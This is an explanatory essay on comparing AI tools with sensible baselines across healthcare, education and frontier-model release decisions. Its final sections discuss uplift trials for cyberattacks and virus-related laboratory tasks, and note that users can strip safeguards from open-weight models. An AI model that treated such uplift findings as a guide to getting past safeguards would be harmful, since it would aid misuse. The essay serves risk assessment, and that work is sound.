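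A 52% failure rate in emergencies is worrying whatever the baseline, but it doesn't show whether people would be safer without the tool. Without it, they might recognise even fewer emergencies, or they might call an ambulance more readily. Symptom-checking apps are another alternative, but their accuracy varies widely. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, found that the accuracy of the apps' advice on where to seek care ranged from 11.5% to about 90%.

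### Three control groups for one therapy chatbot

In mental health trials, the same product can look valuable or almost useless depending on the control group. Suppose people who use a therapy chatbot for eight weeks improve by an average of 4.0 points on a depression scale, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows the effect size, with positive values favouring the product, and roughly how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

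| Control group (invented figures) | Improvement in control group | Product's lead | Effect size | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.30 | 175 |
| Information page | 3.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| General-purpose chatbot | 3.9 points | 0.1 points | 0.02 | 39,000 |

The product is equally good in every row, but a developer with a small budget has a reason to choose the waiting list as the comparison, because it offers the best chance of a positive result.

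Published results point in the same direction, although they come from different products. In a study described by Birk and colleagues, the control group got a curated library of popular online content of the kind people find when they look for help. Their results differed from those of people using purpose-built digital treatments by less than 0.15 standard deviations. In a pilot study, a general-purpose language model reduced symptoms of depression about as much as a chatbot built for mental health, and both did better than a control group that only filled in assessments. The pilot is weak evidence that the two chatbots are equally good, because small studies often miss real differences.

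Part of the explanation is that people tend to report more improvement when they expect a treatment to help, which is known as expectancy. Participants in these trials know whether they have a chatbot or a place on a waiting list, and they usually rate their own symptoms. People on a waiting list may expect no improvement until their turn comes, and some may put off looking for other help. Both would widen the gap between the groups even if the chatbot's therapeutic content had no effect.

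Researchers use the term "digital placebo" for the benefit of using any plausible digital tool, whatever its content. Besides the effect of expecting to improve, it can include the benefits of having a routine and feeling that someone or something is paying attention. To separate this from the effect of the therapy, evaluators need a control group that uses an equally credible tool for a similar amount of time. They should also ask participants how much they expect to improve, after explaining the assigned treatment but before it has had time to work. In the study with the online library, the two groups found their treatments about equally credible and had similar expectations.

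Someone whose depression eases because of a digital placebo still feels better, so a clinic whose patients now wait six months with no support can reasonably count the whole improvement over a waiting list, as long as it lasts. But the clinic should also ask whether a free information page would help nearly as much. For a person who already talks to a general-purpose chatbot, only the last row of the table is relevant. Birk and colleagues suggest that more people may already use chatbots than therapists for mental health support. If so, many people in a "no treatment" group will be using chatbots too, and evaluators should ask them whether they are.

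Pooled results don't show these differences. Birk and colleagues cite an effect size of 0.28 to 0.31 across 39 trials of AI chatbots for depression and anxiety, and 0.26 to 0.28 across 176 trials of mental health apps. These similar effect sizes don't establish that chatbots and apps work equally well, because the trials may have had different kinds of control group.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

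The MASAI trial provides some of the best evidence that an AI system can improve on usual care. Most European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

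In the AI group, screening detected 29% more cancers, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. More detection is not always a benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. This number should rise if screening with AI missed dangerous cancers more often.

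Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AusDoc's headline presents the first row as a 12% cut in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, but that is a difference of only about 11 women, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the AI was not unacceptably worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so the trial narrowly succeeded, but it would have failed with a limit of 15%.

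The MASAI result still strongly supports using AI in programmes like Sweden's, where it saves a lot of work and finds more cancers without more false alarms. It is a weaker guide for programmes with only one reader per mammogram. Copying the MASAI procedure there would add work, because two radiologists would read the riskiest images, though it might also improve detection more than it did in Sweden.

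Other trials are less clear. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined three trials, including MASAI, and found that screening with AI detected 13% more cancers, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. Five non-randomised studies gave a more precise estimate of 22% more. Ciurescu and colleagues trust the randomised evidence more, because differences between the groups of women could explain the gains in the non-randomised studies. They also note that radiologists adopted an earlier generation of detection software in the early 2000s. A large study of ordinary practice later found that it had not improved accuracy and had made some measures worse.

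### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model in ordinary primary care. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician makes the final decision.

In the first large study, Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Independent doctors who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When GPT-4.1 graded visits, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so grading with a language model would have made the tool look better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients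 in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

A randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients then ran from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

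Treatment failures were slightly more common with the AI before adjustment and less common after it. The adjustment was needed because the researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients, which left the two groups with different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The estimate favoured the AI within 14 of the 16 clinics. The "23% decrease in treatment failures" reported in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) is the adjusted figure, and readers need to know the unadjusted result too.

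AI Consult did improve the notes. A panel of doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the tool works by pointing out gaps in the notes, so it could improve them more than it improves care. The trial found no clear difference in several specific decisions, including the correct use of antibiotics and the treatment of high blood pressure.

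Testing the model's advice alone would also have given too favourable a result here. The panel rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72%.

The trial's main outcome may also have missed some benefits. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold until AI Consult drew attention to his fast heart rate. The clinician then heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She says she would otherwise have sent him home. An undetected heart defect might not cause treatment failure within 14 days, so a case like this might not affect the main result. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference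 in treatment failures would take about 139,000 people.

Penda's usual care was also unusually good. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added simple decision trees to its record system to remind clinicians how to treat common conditions. Within a year, while other improvement work was also under way, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. AI Consult might therefore achieve more at a clinic with lower standards. Such a clinic should also consider decision trees, which might provide much of the improvement without a language model.

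The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The model costs about 4 cents per patient, so if the best estimate is right, each failure avoided costs about $8 in model fees. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the fees. These figures leave out the cost of building the tool and training staff. Penda has already paid much of that and has good reason to keep using AI Consult while it collects more data. The case is weaker for a health system starting from nothing, though a newer model than GPT-4o might do better.

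### What US device clearance requires

Regulatory clearance is a poor substitute for a comparison with usual care. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference does not raise new kinds of safety questions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask for clinical data to support this.

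The route does not generally require evidence of better results for patients, and the new device doesn't have to beat a simple score or even the predicate. Small losses could therefore add up. Suppose the first device has a sensitivity of 90%, and the regulator treats a difference of 2 percentage points as too small to matter. If each new device is 2 points worse than the last and becomes the next predicate, the fifth successor will have a sensitivity of 80%.

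Clearance also doesn't guarantee that a device will work at a particular hospital. Kim and colleagues cite a commercial AI product from Pacmed that had regulatory clearance in Europe. When researchers tested it at an independent hospital, its accuracy fell so far that it needed retraining. Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 56 publications and official documents and found large differences between countries in the evidence that regulators expect.

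A hospital considering a cleared device can use the FDA's public summary to identify the device's predicate and check which tests the manufacturer ran. If those tests measured only accuracy against a reference standard, the hospital still has to find out how well its own staff perform without the device.

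## Testing AI in education against teaching without it

Few studies of AI in education can show whether students learn more with it than they would without it. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed 868 papers new to their repository of research on AI in schools. Of these, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which compare similar groups without assigning people at random. Only 32 met the reviewers' standard for strong causal evidence. In the previous review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), 20 of 818 papers had met it, which brings the total to 52 of 1,686, or about 3%.

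The share is low partly because most of the papers had other aims, such as describing how people use AI or building new tools. But even among the 201 new trials and quasi-experiments, only 16% met the standard. The reviewers may have missed some good studies because a language model did most of the first screening.

Schools have less evidence to go on than universities. Five of the 28 new papers on tools for students came from US schools, and the previous review had found none. The results are mixed, as these examples from the November review show:

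| Students | With AI | Without AI | Effect of AI on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,423 in Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini in half of maths lessons | Standard lessons | Scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| 58 in US high schools | Interactive textbook with quizzes and feedback | Static digital textbook | Higher scores, including 3–7 days later |
| 6,997 in US middle schools | Maths practice platform with an AI tutor | The same platform | No overall improvement |
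| 124 biology students | Chatbot that uses a textbook's words and pictures | Searching the textbook | No significant advantage |
| 50 student teachers in Germany | Chatbot for analysing physics data | Excel | No significant difference |

The AI tutor on the maths platform slowed students down, so they answered fewer practice questions. The German student teachers enjoyed the chatbot more than Excel, so they would have favoured it in a survey. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems more useful for understanding new material than for producing work, but that neither use consistently improves learning.

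A trial that finds no difference can still favour AI if the control group received teaching that takes a lot of staff time. In one German trial, students who received AI feedback on their essays wrote about as well afterwards as those who received feedback from teachers. If further trials confirm this, a school could save many hours of marking.

Saving teachers' time can also harm students, and a study that measures only preparation time would not detect this. In an English trial, ChatGPT cut lesson preparation by 25 minutes a week with no detected loss in the quality of the plans. But in a Turkish trial with 193 teachers, students whose teachers had a chatbot became less motivated than those whose teachers carried on as usual. Exam scores did not change on average, but they fell among students of weaker teachers.

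### Why a control group is not enough

Suppose one class gets feedback on its essays from ChatGPT and another gets no feedback. If the first class improves more, the reason may be the feedback itself, which a teacher or classmate could also have given. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, looked for this problem in the studies behind two influential meta-analyses. Deng and colleagues had reported that ChatGPT improved academic performance by 0.70 standard deviations, and Wang and Fan had reported 0.87. An effect of 0.70 would move an average student above about three-quarters of the control group.

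Lawson and colleagues checked whether both groups had the same teaching methods, the same practice for the final test and the same learning time. Their results for the 63 comparisons in the first meta-analysis were:

| Same in both groups? | Yes or probably | No or probably not | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching methods | 11 | 19 | 33 |
| Practice for the test | 14 | 6 | 28 |
| Learning time | 21 | 4 | 38 |
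| All three | 6 | 20 | 37 |

The second row leaves out 15 comparisons that had no direct test of learning. Of the 19 known mismatches in teaching methods, 18 favoured ChatGPT, as did all six known mismatches in practice. In 20 comparisons, the researchers described the control condition with little more than a label, such as "traditional instruction", so readers cannot tell what the control students did.

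ChatGPT did better in 27 of the comparisons that had a proper final test, but only one of these demonstrably matched the groups on all three features, while 11 did not and 15 were unclear. Only one other comparison with a proper test was demonstrably matched, and ChatGPT did worse in it.

If every unclear feature was the same in both groups, 43 of the 63 comparisons pass. That count is probably too high, because methods matched in only 11 of the 30 comparisons where they were clear. At that rate, about 23 of the 63 would have matched methods, but this is a rough estimate because researchers who described their methods fully may have designed their studies differently from those who did not.

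Mismatches can also make AI look worse. In a Brazilian trial that Walker and colleagues include, students who used ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing a presentation, while the control group spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later, perhaps because they had studied for less time. In *ChatGPT in Education*, Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025) warn that the published averages may overstate or understate ChatGPT's benefits. They audited some of the studies in the first meta-analysis and found that few clearly described what each group did and also used a valid measure of learning.

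The second meta-analysis provides little independent support for the first, because 31 of its 51 articles were also in the first. Lawson and colleagues analysed 46 comparisons from the second meta-analysis and found that only 3 were demonstrably matched, although 29 counted as matched on the charitable reading.

It also had errors of its own. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* describes numerous data extraction mistakes, inconsistent reporting and problems in the analysis. The journal withdrew the paper on April 22, 2026, in a *Retraction Note* (Wang and Fan, 2026). 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) quotes Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, as saying that readers had accessed the paper almost 400,000 times within a month.

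The retraction removes the estimate of 0.87, but it does not show that ChatGPT has no effect, and it does not apply to the first meta-analysis. Williamson's article *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* describes how Bartoš and colleagues reviewed almost 70 meta-analyses. They found signs that researchers were more likely to publish positive results, and that the studies differed so much that an average meant little. They still thought it plausible that AI helps people learn.

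### The dispute between Clark and Kozma

Education researchers were debating comparisons between teaching with and without a new technology long before ChatGPT. As Lawson and colleagues explain, Clark argued in 1983 that a medium does not affect learning by itself. He thought that when students learn more from a new technology, it is usually because they also received different content or better teaching methods. Kozma replied in 1991 that each medium has distinct capabilities, which can improve learning when teachers combine them with suitable methods.

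In the essay example, Clark would credit the feedback, since students could have received it without ChatGPT. A defender of Kozma could answer that one teacher cannot respond to 30 students within seconds, so the software makes a different kind of teaching possible. The disagreement is about whether another medium could deliver the same method. For feedback, it usually could in principle, but a school may not be able to afford enough teachers to provide it.

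Cost therefore matters more to a school than it did to either side of the dispute. A researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT itself causes learning has to keep the teaching methods the same. A school deciding whether to buy a product can compare the whole package with its current lessons, as Lawson and colleagues accept, as long as it does not credit the entire gain to the AI. It should also ask whether it could get the same improvement for less money, for instance by having students mark each other's work.

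Keeping everything equal can also hide an advantage. If students learn the same material in half the time with AI, a trial that requires equal time may not detect the saving. Lawson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that researchers interested in speed study it directly.

### Why students should take the final test without AI

A student who uses AI during a test may get a high score without having learned anything. In seven of the 63 comparisons from the first meta-analysis, the group taught with ChatGPT could also use it on the final test. In one of these studies, that group translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand. If the aim is to train translators who will use AI at work, a test with AI makes sense, but then both groups should have it.

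In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured performance both with and without AI in a trial of nearly 1,000students at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or computers.

The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a simple GPT-4 chatbot similar to ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

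| Condition | Practice score, with any AI provided | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

These scores are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of each chatbot. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no clear difference to exam scores. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on exam scores runs from about 3 percentage points lower to 2 points higher.

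A developer could make GPT Tutor look much better by leaving out part of this table. The practice scores alone suggest a very large gain. Comparing exam scores only between the two chatbot groups would show GPT Tutor ahead by 5 points, but would leave out that students with only books and notes did as well as the GPT Tutor group.

The students were poor judges of what they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than they would have otherwise, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam. When Bastani and colleagues tested GPT Base on the practice problems, it gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but they think its mistakes were not the main reason for the lower exam scores. Students often asked for the answer and so missed the practice of working it out. If this explanation is right, a more accurate model would not solve the problem.

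Later studies show that an ordinary chatbot can also help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Half the groups could use any AI tool. The others had the same reading material and could use the internet, but not AI. Everyone then took a test without help.

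Students in the control group answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access to AI raised this by 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations. On another unaided test about a week later, the advantage was 5.1 points. Access to AI did not change total learning time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching for information.

Students who mainly used AI to explain ideas kept their gains, while those who had it write for them wrote better essays only while they had access to it. This fits the Turkish results, but the students chose how to use AI, so differences between the students could also explain the finding. They were also university students with high average grades, so the results may not hold in a typical school.

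Contractor and Reyes also combined their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments and found an average effect of 0.18 standard deviations. Individual results varied widely, and the effect for the Turkish students with GPT Base was −0.19. The average is about a quarter of the 0.70 in the first meta-analysis. Different choices of studies and outcomes could explain some of that gap, but 0.18 is a more cautious estimate for a school to start from.

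### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools also use AI to decide which students to help. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which applied machine learning to more than 40 pieces of information about each student to predict whether they would graduate on time. Schools saw each student's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined the predictions that Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System made for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. The system could therefore sort students by risk, but this does not show that it helped any of them graduate.

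To estimate the system's effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose scores were just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. These students were very similar, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably come from the label. Being labelled high risk instead of moderate risk raised the graduation rate by an estimated 5 percentage points or so, but the confidence interval ran from a 2-point decrease to a 12-point increase. The system may have helped, but the data do not rule out that it made no difference.

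The comparison also shows only how the high-risk label affected students near the cut-off, not what would have happened if Wisconsin had never built DEWS. If counsellors helped high-risk students by spending less time on moderate-risk ones, the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the benefit to the state as a whole.

The effect may be uncertain partly because schools had to work out for themselves what to do with the labels, and even accurate labels help students only if schools act on them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what help students received.

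Perdomo and colleagues then considered a simpler way to choose whom to help, using only information about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average family circumstances. Adding information about individual students improved the predictions only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that directing help to students in high-risk schools would have raised graduation rates by at least as much as DEWS did.

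The simpler method would also have avoided a flaw in the DEWS scores. Among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, white students scored around 0.35 and other students around 0.6. A lower score meant a higher predicted risk, so a school that helped students in order of predicted risk would have helped these white students first.

The argument for the simpler method relies on past data, and no school system has tested it in a trial. It assumes that help works equally well for every student who is not already very likely to graduate. If the students at greatest risk benefit most, individual scores could be more useful than the analysis suggests. Counsellors also have to decide whom to see first within a school, and struggling students in a successful school might get less help. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their findings to places with very different populations,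 such as New York City.

Trials elsewhere also give little reason to expect large benefits from early warning systems. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 schools across three Midwestern states, where the systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

### A trial for a school district

Suppose a school district wants to help 1,800 students who are behind in maths. An AI tutor would cost $150 per student for a year, including training and equipment, while small-group tutoring by a person would cost $900. These prices, and the results below, are invented.

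The district chooses the students by their scores on last year's test and gives them all three half-hour sessions a week. It then randomly assigns 600 students to each of three groups:

- **AI tutor:** All 600 use the AI tutor during the sessions.
- **Same time:** All 600 use the district's existing textbooks and practice software, and staff go over the answers with them.
- **Same money:** The $90,000 that the AI tutor costs for 600 students pays for 100 places with human tutors. The district allocates the places by lottery, and the other 500 students use existing materials.

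*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an experiment with a related design, in which 274 people received maths hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no hints. But the ChatGPT and human tutor groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the study does not show that ChatGPT's hints were better.

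Suppose the AI tutor in the district's trial raises final test scores by 0.12 standard deviations compared with existing materials, and a human tutor raises them by 0.30, close to the average of 0.29 that Contractor and Reyes cite for structured tutoring programmes. Only one in six students in the same-money group has a human tutor, so that group's average gain is 0.05. Suppose also that students with no extra sessions would have scored 0.10 lower than those who used existing materials.

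| What the AI group is compared with | AI's advantage, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| No extra sessions | 0.22 |
| Same time with existing materials | 0.12 |
| Same money spent on human tutoring | 0.07 |
| Only the students who had a human tutor | −0.18 |

The district needs the two middle rows. The first row includes the effect of the extra practice time in the AI's result. The last row leaves out the 500 students who had no tutor, which makes the AI look worse than it is for a district with a fixed budget.

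The choice between AI and human tutoring depends heavily on price. If human tutoring cost less than $375 per student, it would produce a larger average gain than the AI for the same money. The district might also prefer a large gain for the 100 students who are furthest behind to a small gain for all 600. The lottery makes the trial fair, but the district doesn't have to assign tutoring by lottery afterwards.

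To measure the AI's effect, the district can compare the 600 students who have it with all 1,100 who use existing materials. If earlier test scores explain half the variation in final scores, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.10. With the results above, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's advantage over existing materials would be about 0.05 to 0.19. Its advantage over spending the same money on tutoring would be less certain, with an interval of about 0 to 0.14.

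Assigning whole schools instead of individual students would stop students in different groups from sharing the AI tutor, but it would make the results much less precise. If a tenth of the variation in scores came from differences between schools, 600 students in ten schools would provide only about as much information as 87 students assigned individually.

The district should include every student in the results, even those who rarely log in to the AI tutor. In the Middlebury experiment, only about two-thirds of the students with access to AI used it. The average effect of access was 0.27 standard deviations, and the estimated effect of using AI was 0.40. A district that pays for every student needs the effect of access, though a vendor might prefer to report the larger figure.

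As in trials of therapy chatbots, the district should ask students in all three groups whether they use other chatbots. It should not forbid them to, because using other chatbots is part of usual practice.

Students should take the final test without AI, and someone who did not design the tutor or the practice materials should write the questions. They should take another such test several months later, since Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether AI produces lasting gains. If the AI group's lead has disappeared by then but the students with human tutors are still ahead, the district would have a good reason to choose human tutoring, even though it reaches fewer students.

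## Deciding whether to release a powerful general-purpose model

The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder task than a school district that can test an AI tutor on the students who would use it. People will use the model for almost anything, and a few may try to use it for an attack. Before release, the developer has to estimate the model's marginal risk, which is how much it would add to the harm people can already do without it.

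Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it. They were writing about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but the steps are useful for other models too:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without the model.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
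4. Look for evidence of what the model adds.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Skipping the second and third steps can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A chatbot that accurately describes a pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. But a model can also make an existing threat worse. People have long used photo-editing software to make fake sexual images of others, and Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk because they made this much easier for non-experts.

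In early 2024, the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was judged to be low, but such judgements go out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The threats in those six studies may still be serious, but the studies alone do not show that open models make them worse. The six steps are also not enough to decide on a release because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the steps do not weigh the risk against the benefits or account for the downsides of withholding a model.

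### Capability scores and uplift

A model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge can be a poor guide to its marginal risk. Suppose an evaluator sets 100 tasks related to a threat, and people with only the internet can complete 60 of them. Two models then attempt the same tasks:

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model completes alone | 65 | 45 |
| Of these, tasks people could already complete | 58 | 20 |
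| Tasks the model adds | 7 | 25 |
| Tasks people can complete with the internet and the model | 67 | 85 |

Model A has the higher score, but Model B adds more than three times as much to what people could already do. A developer who withheld A because of its score and released B would release the riskier model.

People often fail to recognise when a model is right, but the table is based on the assumption that they always do. Evaluators therefore run uplift studies, which randomly assign people to attempt the tasks with the internet alone or with the internet and the AI.

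The most recent large trial tested whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned it from RAND, a research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half had models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

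AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. It helped novices most with the first steps.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards. That is appropriate if the developer plans to release a model with similar safeguards, but the result understates the risk of an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards.

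### What uplift studies can miss

The largest laboratory trial used models without their safety filters. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that represent steps in making a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

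These results are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to 2.6 times the control group's rate. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

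Counting only the participants who finished also leaves out partial progress. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. A group of attackers with a year to work might turn that progress into success, but an eight-week trial cannot show whether they would.

Results on computer-based tasks have been very different from those in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as those with only the internet. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that most of the study's 57 participants completed one task each, and that only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests.

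One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires practical skills that a chatbot can't easily teach. Bad advice from the models also contributed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the conversations and notebooks from the eight-week trial. For one task, 60 people with AI requested materials, but only 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so a new trial might find more uplift.

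Release schedules make it hard to keep such evidence current. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, notes that developers launched four new frontier models during the laboratory trial. Four people had worked on the trial for over a year. METR proposes running large trials about every six months to check the faster tests that developers use before each release.

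This would work only if a developer could respond to a bad result by tightening the safeguards or withdrawing the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have copies. Trials with novices also provide little evidence about teams of experts, who are harder to recruit and may need less help to cause serious harm. And a study of how much AI helps people does not measure what an AI agent could do by itself.

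An attacker also needs materials, money and a motive, so even a precise measure of uplift does not measure risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This is an informed guess, but it shows why a reviewer should not assume that five times the uplift means five times the risk.

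### The moving baseline

A reviewer can compare a new model with having no AI or with the best model people can already use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a weapons-related uplift trial in which the result was 1.70 times the control group's with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4. Opus 4's result was 153% higher than the control group's, but only about 49% higher than Sonnet 4's.

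If every reviewer uses the best existing model as the baseline, a large risk can build up in small steps, much as losses can accumulate along a chain of medical devices. Suppose a novice without AI has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous project. Reviewers approve any model that multiplies the current chance by no more than 1.25, and ten successive models each multiply it by 1.2. All ten pass and the chance rises to 6.2%, but no reviewer assesses the whole increase.

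Each review may still be right about its own model. Blocking only the tenth release would have kept the chance at 5.2%, so that model's marginal risk is one percentage point. A developer deciding on a single release needs this figure. A government writing rules for all ten, or a developer planning a long series of models, needs the total increase of 5.2 points. System cards should therefore report both the marginal risk and the total increase, measuring the total against a fixed baseline such as people with a search engine and no AI.

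Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a developer can build a moving baseline into its risk ratings. In November, the company rated Beam, its first open-weight model, as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. One condition for that rating is that a model does not materially expand the threats "relative to comparable open-weight models".

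There is a good argument for using existing open-weight models as the baseline, since nobody can withdraw the copies people already have. But nobody can withdraw Beam either, so it is now part of the baseline for the next open-weight model.

### Competitor clauses

A developer's safety framework can include a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards when a rival has released a similar model without them. The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards prevent little harm if attackers can use the rival's model, but still inconvenience other users, since the safeguarded model may refuse ordinary scientific questions. A careful developer that loses its customers may also lose its influence on the industry.

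The main danger is that the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone. If one company drops a safeguard, a second can cite the first, and a third can cite both. Each developer also has a commercial reason to decide that a rival's model is similar enough to its own.

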